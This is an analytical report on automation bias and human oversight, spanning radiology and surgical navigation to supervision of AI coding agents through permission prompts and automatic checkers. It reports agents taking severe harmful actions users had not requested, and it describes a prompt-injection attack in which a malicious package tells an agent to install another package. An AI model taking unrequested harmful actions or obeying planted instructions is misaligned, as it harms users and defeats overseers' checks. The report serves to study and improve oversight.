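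Measuring how often an expert catches planted errors takes many cases. A radiologist who catches 16 of 20 could have a true detection rate from 56% to 94%. If one mammogram in 50 were planted, 20 planted cases would mean reading 1,000 mammograms, a few weeks' work for a busy screener. Surgeons who do 20 navigated operations a year would need far longer. Shifting the display while a surgeon is drilling would also be dangerous. A hospital could instead shift it during the landmark check before the first cut, and have the system correct the display and reveal the test before the operation continues.

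### A second person or a required pause

A second person could confirm the position before a step that cannot be undone, such as opening the bone beside an artery. If each person catches 80% of display errors and their misses are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. But their misses are unlikely to be independent when both are looking at the same wrong crosshairs. If the second person catches only half of what the first missed, 10% get past both.

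Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. In the mammography experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, even pairs of radiologists found fewer cancers with the AI than without it. A second surgeon would be more useful checking a different source of evidence, for instance listening to the Doppler while the first watches the screen.

Checking during a required pause adds almost no delay, because the team has to wait anyway. The best evidence that a pause increases checking is a tentative result from Lorenz and colleagues, whose participants checked more when the aid waited before acting. It is not known whether surgeons would use the pause to check or just wait for it to end. When a patient is bleeding, even a short pause may do more harm than the error it is meant to prevent.

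### Bonuses, accountability and lawsuits

Paying people for accuracy did not help in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. When people had to type in the right value after flagging an error, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. The burden is much greater for surgeons, who have to register the patient again or carry on without navigation if they find that the crosshairs are off. A faster way to repair the registration might therefore improve checking more than a reward would.

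Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students searched for targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students whom the researchers held accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested accountability with airline pilots in a flight simulator and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did perform better, whatever the researchers had told them, but they may have been more careful people.

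For doctors, accountability includes the risk of a lawsuit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study, published in NEJM AI in June 2025, of how potential jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI. Michael Bernstein, who led the earlier experiment with sham AI results on chest X-rays, and his colleagues presented more than 1,300 members of the public with two hypothetical cases, a missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer.

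Participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that 72.9% then sided with the patient for the bleed and 78.7% for the cancer. For the bleed, the share was about 56% without AI and half when the AI had missed it too. Information about the AI's error rate made participants more lenient toward the radiologist. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, knowing how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third.

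The higher chance of losing in court should, by itself, change a radiologist's decisions only moderately. Suppose a radiologist who worried only about losing in court would order another scan whenever the chance of a bleed was above 1%. An AI flag raises the chance of losing from about 56% to 73%, which would lower that threshold to about 0.77%. But the flag might also make patients more likely to sue, and radiologists' fear may not be proportional to the risk. Some radiologists in the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues felt this pressure even about findings they did not believe. Bernstein is concerned that doctors will order more unnecessary scans, raising costs and worrying patients.

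This pressure is one-sided, because no jury hears about the radiologist who rightly overrules a false flag and spares the patient a scan. In Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the law professor Brian Sheppard, a co-author of the research, likewise says that several biases give radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI.

A follow-up experiment suggests that evidence of checking can remove most of the penalty. It used the same brain-bleed case as before, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that 282 mock jurors took part. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions of the case. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared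 with 52.9% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Liability could therefore encourage radiologists to judge first, if they know about the finding and have time for two readings. But it would reward visible checking, and the Berlin students showed that people can open the right evidence without taking it in. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that it is unknown whether a double reading would also help a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality. Both liability experiments measured jurors' opinions, and neither had radiologists read scans.

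In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, according to Bettelheim. Such laws could make it safer for doctors to overrule a false flag. But if the laws also covered doctors who followed wrong advice without checking, those doctors would bear less of the loss, which leads people to check less in the model by Huang and colleagues. Protecting only doctors who had made a reasonable check would avoid this problem.

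### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they help people catch a machine's errors.

| Remedy | What the tests found | Tested on experts? | Time pressure varied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judging before seeing the answer | Protects the search, but people still abandon correct answers | Yes | Yes, on non-experts |
| 2. Practice with machine failures | Far fewer errors of the kind practised, no effect on another kind | No | No |
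| 3. Explanations | Helpful in other fields, little protection for physicians | Yes | Not in the tests on physicians |
| 4. Accountability | Helped students, no significant effect on pilots | Yes, pilots | No |
| 5. A second person | Pairs of radiologists still found fewer cancers with AI | Yes | No |
| 6. A required pause | More checking in one comparison with other possible explanations | Not on clinicians | No |
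| 7. Planted errors in routine work | Practical, but no test here of whether they improve checking | Used on radiologists to measure misses | No |
| 8. Confidence scores and guidance on request | No useful comparison | Used with experts | No |

Practice with failures had the largest measured effect, but it was tested on only 23 students in one laboratory. Judging first ranks above it because the evidence comes from several kinds of study, including some with radiologists. The two should work well together, since practice could teach surgeons what a wrong display looks like, and committing to a position first would give them something to compare the display with. None of these experiments tested either remedy on surgeons under time pressure.

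## What this implies for human oversight of fast, capable AI

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as running commands on a computer. Before it deletes a file or installs software, it may show a permission prompt, which the user approves or rejects. The user is in a position like that of a surgeon with a navigation display, because the machine is usually right and every check delays the work. Most of the evidence comes from software developers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

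### Findings that carry over

People who supervise agents also miss rare faults in a long run of safe output. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew researchers were evaluating them but not what was being measured. Partway through a coding session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

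The Berlin students' checking declined much less than the testers', but the researchers had told the students to verify every diagnosis. The testers had no such instruction and were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would not have affected them. The testers who reached the fiftieth prompt may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one command in 1,000 were dangerous. Users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything. Plans are easier than permission prompts to judge against what the user wants, and people can reject a plan simply because they would do the job differently.

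The problem of shared evidence also applies to AI oversight. Anthropic ran the same dangerous commands past an automatic checker, which blocked 937 of them (89%). Adding the testers' rejections would have stopped only six of the 116 it let through, compared with about 16 if their rejections had been unrelated to the checker's. People therefore tended to miss the commands that the checker missed.

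Users may also take an agent's silence as a sign of safety, as some German radiologists may have done with mammograms tagged as normal. Anthropic's automatic checker lets actions it classifies as safe go ahead without asking the user. An agent may also stop to ask questions when it is unsure, so a user may assume that an agent that asks none has understood the task. Nobody seems to have tested whether these assumptions lead people to supervise agents less closely.

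Developers who check one kind of output carefully may neglect another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about the code agents write and the actions agents ask to perform. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. An action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the finished code, so even a perfect code review could miss it. However, some of the seven kinds are often harmless, and it may be reasonable to approve web access, for example, without close review.

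Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more actions. These self-reports from volunteers cannot show that awareness makes anyone less careful, but they fit the experiments in which brief warnings failed to protect radiologists.

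### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

A user can supervise an agent by approving each action, or by letting it run and interrupting it if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users move from the first method towards the second as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, typically about 45 seconds.

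Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users can correct the agent at each prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt it, while experienced users watch it work and step in when necessary. If this is right, part of the rise in interruptions comes from corrections that would once have been counted as rejected prompts, and users could be correcting the agent no more often than before.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. Many interruptions are also not corrections. People stopped the agent to supply missing technical context or correct it in 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%.

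Moray's objection applies here, since nobody knows how many turns needed an interruption. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10% of a newcomer's turns and, because experienced users give it harder work, in 20% of theirs. A newcomer who interrupts 5% of turns could catch at most half of the errors, and an experienced user who interrupts 9% could catch at most 45%. The experienced user would interrupt nearly twice as often, yet the largest share of errors they could catch would be smaller. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks may explain some of the rise in interruptions. It also reports that over five months its own staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. More interruptions and fewer interventions can both be signs of good supervision, and only a count of missed errors would show whether supervision improved.

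*SWE-chat* (2026), which studied real coding sessions using data from outside Anthropic, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, with no clear change over time. They far more often let it finish and then asked for a correction, which they did after about 46% of prompts. Many developers therefore supervise mainly by judging the result. In the same sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found the opposite, particularly on complex tasks.

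Whether users can safely give up approvals depends on the kind of harm. If an error builds up over several minutes, the user can interrupt it and often undo the damage so far. But a single command that deletes a database will finish before anyone can react. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public service appear irreversible. If an agent asked for approval only before those, a job of 200 actions would need one or two approvals instead of 200, and the user would have more reason to read each request. The estimate comes from an AI classifying individual actions with limited context, so a real system would mislabel some actions.

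Developers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. *Hedwig* (2026) reports that 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. On this evidence, the move from approving actions to interrupting them looks more like a sensible change of method than neglect, except where it also removes the check before an irreversible step.

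### Where the comparison with surgery breaks down

A surgeon who doubts the crosshairs can check them independently by touching bone, and a developer who can run the code can see whether it works. But a person reviewing an AI's legal advice or medical summary may have to repeat much of the work to check it. Anthropic notes that this makes software unusually easy to supervise, and that supervision may change more slowly with experience in fields where checking the work takes the same expertise as doing it. Results from coding may therefore be too optimistic for other fields.

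The reviewer may also be less able than the machine, even at judging where things are. *FlowBench* (2026) compared people with leading AI models on questions about the positions of objects in a scene. On questions with a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, people answered 71.3% correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 85.6% correctly. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only rough.

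If each question had two possible answers and the errors were independent, the person and the model would disagree on about 35 questions in 100, and the model would be right on 25 of those. As with the accurate aids in the laboratory, the person would usually do better to defer. But the disagreements would still help the reviewer decide where to look for further evidence, if any exists, because the model would be wrong in 29% of them, compared with 14% of all questions.

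Human errors in that test came mainly from failing to update the scene after something moved. When a movement changed which object was in front, people were right only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer would have been correct before the movement. A navigation system makes the same kind of error when it still shows the brain where it was before surgery. If a reviewer and a machine both rely on an outdated picture, their answers would match but be wrong.

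Strong models still make mistakes that people can spot at a glance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

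These figures are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong. But they show that a model can be better than its reviewer on average and still need checking on some simple tasks. A glance at the mugs catches most errors. Judging distances in a cluttered scene takes longer, and the person may be worse at it than the model. A reviewer with little time should therefore look first for errors that people catch easily, even if the model makes more errors elsewhere.

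Asking a model the same question several times could also expose some of its mistakes, but an answer that is wrong in the same way every time would look reliable. The five best models answered every group of related questions correctly at least once in repeated tries, so many of their errors did not occur on every try. Repetition is less promising on harder visual questions. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which includes only questions that people can solve, the best of eight models answered only 65.6% correctly within three tries.

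Unlike a knocked reference frame, an attacker can hide faults where the user is least likely to look. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a web page or file, hoping that an agent will read and follow them. Anthropic commissioned tests that tried 72 such attacks ten times each on three of its models with the automatic checker on, and none succeeded. Even if these were a random sample of attacks, 72 failures would not rule out a 4% success rate, and attackers adapt. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls for more independent confirmation and describes an attack that perhaps no such checker could stop, in which a malicious software package contains instructions for the agent to install another package before running some tests. That would look like routine setup to a hurried developer.

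### How much one reviewer can catch

Surgeons follow one patient at a time, but one person may have to review the output of many agents. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that reviewing code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day, of which 0.5% are faulty. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each check can make 160 checks in eight hours without a break, and catches 80% of the faults in the outputs checked. Suppose also that halving the time per check allows 320 checks but lowers the share of faults caught to 55%. The table compares random checks with checks guided by an automatic flag, which ranks the outputs so that the first 160 contain 60% of the faults and the first 320 contain 70%.

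| How the reviewer works | Outputs checked | Faults among them | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, three minutes each | 160 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Random, 90 seconds each | 320 | 1.6 | 0.88 |
| Flagged first, three minutes each | 160 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Flagged first, 90 seconds each | 320 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| All outputs, three minutes each (50 hours' work) | 1,000 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

A reviewer who checks outputs at random catches about one fault in eight, however conscientious they are. The flag nearly quadruples the number of faults caught without any extra work. Hurrying helps the reviewer who checks at random, because the extra outputs are as likely to be faulty as the first ones. But it hurts the reviewer with the flag, who gives up careful checks of the outputs most likely to be faulty to make quick checks of less likely ones.

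Even among the flagged outputs, only about one in 53 is faulty, which is rare enough for the rare-target effect to reduce the reviewer's 80% detection rate. Two faults a day remain among the 840 outputs that the flag ranked lower, and the reviewer would not know if that number rose. They could spend an hour a day checking 20 of these outputs, chosen at random. At the assumed rates, they would find a fault about once in 26 working days, so it could take months to notice that the flag had become less accurate. Planting known faults among the outputs would reveal a decline sooner if the planted faults resembled real ones.

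The example also leaves out delay. If an output takes effect at once, a check seven hours later can only limit the damage from an error. If every output had to wait for someone's approval, the system could release only 160 a day, which few organisations would accept. Organisations would be under pressure to speed up the checks instead.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires the system to help the overseer stay aware of it. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

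These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, it moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations. Surgical guidance would normally follow the later date. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk categories, so Article 14 will not apply to the permission prompts that developers see.

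American law treats time more directly. Some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, a tool for time-critical decisions does not qualify for this exemption because the clinician is unlikely to have time for that review, so its maker has to meet the requirements for medical devices. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, so CAD and AI overlays are regulated as devices however much time their users have.

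The American approach puts more of the burden on the product, because a hurried person may be a poor safeguard. Article 14 relies more on the overseer, although it also requires the provider to make oversight possible. Neither sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch, so a hospital could train its staff about automation bias and give them a stop button without knowing whether they would notice a wrong display.

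### The dispute over whether oversight works

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green argues that the policies make matters worse by giving false assurance. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a person will supervise it, then blame that person when it fails. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

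The results from mammography and permission prompts support the first part of this argument, and an example from war illustrates the second. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to list potential targets. They cite evidence that analysts often approved targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes within seconds. They argue that, to the extent that the analysts had no reasonable time to verify a target, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. Blaming the analysts' psychology would divert attention from whoever decided how fast they had to work.

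The law can also give organisations a reason to keep a reviewer in name only. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Van Kolfschooten (2024) examines whether patients could use this right to refuse automated medical decisions in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, and notes that scholars have criticised the right as ineffective in practice. An organisation might argue that a decision was not solely automated because someone had clicked "approve", even if that person approves everything.

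Others reply that these failures are reasons to design oversight better and to measure it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: overseers need enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, control over their own conduct, and intentions that suit the role. These conditions help to locate a failure. A developer at a permission prompt has the power to stop the agent, but may see only a long command that doesn't show what it will affect. The reviewer with 1,000 outputs a day may have good information about each one but too little time to use it.

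In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer and colleagues propose using signal detection theory to measure how well overseers spot faults separately from how willing they are to report them. Anthropic's experiment shows why both matter. If the testers rejected safe prompts at the 3% rate of ordinary users, they were four to five times as likely to reject a dangerous prompt as a safe one, so they could distinguish the two to some extent but approved most of both. The fall from 17% to 5% could mean that they had stopped reading or that they now needed a stronger reason to object. Knowing how often they rejected safe prompts at each stage would help show which, but Anthropic does not report this.

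Measuring reviewers' performance addresses Green's objection only if somebody acts on a bad result. If an organisation finds that its reviewers catch 14% of dangerous actions and carries on as before, the measurement adds to the false assurance. Green and those who want to improve oversight would both reject a reviewer whose performance nobody has tested, so they agree on more than the dispute suggests.

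A third view is that people should sometimes check a superior machine less, because needless overruling also causes errors. Anthropic argues that a legal duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits if customers let its agents run longer, but the 13.6% figure from its testers is evidence for the claim. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

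The case for checking less is strongest when the user can undo the machine's mistakes and an independent test has shown that the machine is better at that particular kind of task. An average over all tasks is not enough, as the miscounted mugs show. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

Users can also reduce the harm from unchecked errors. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause damage in the wrong hands. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses mentioned limits on what agents can do, a clear view of their actions, or a way to reverse them. Copies of files and restricted permissions make this fairly easy in software. Surgeons have fewer ways to do this because they cannot restore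 a damaged optic nerve.
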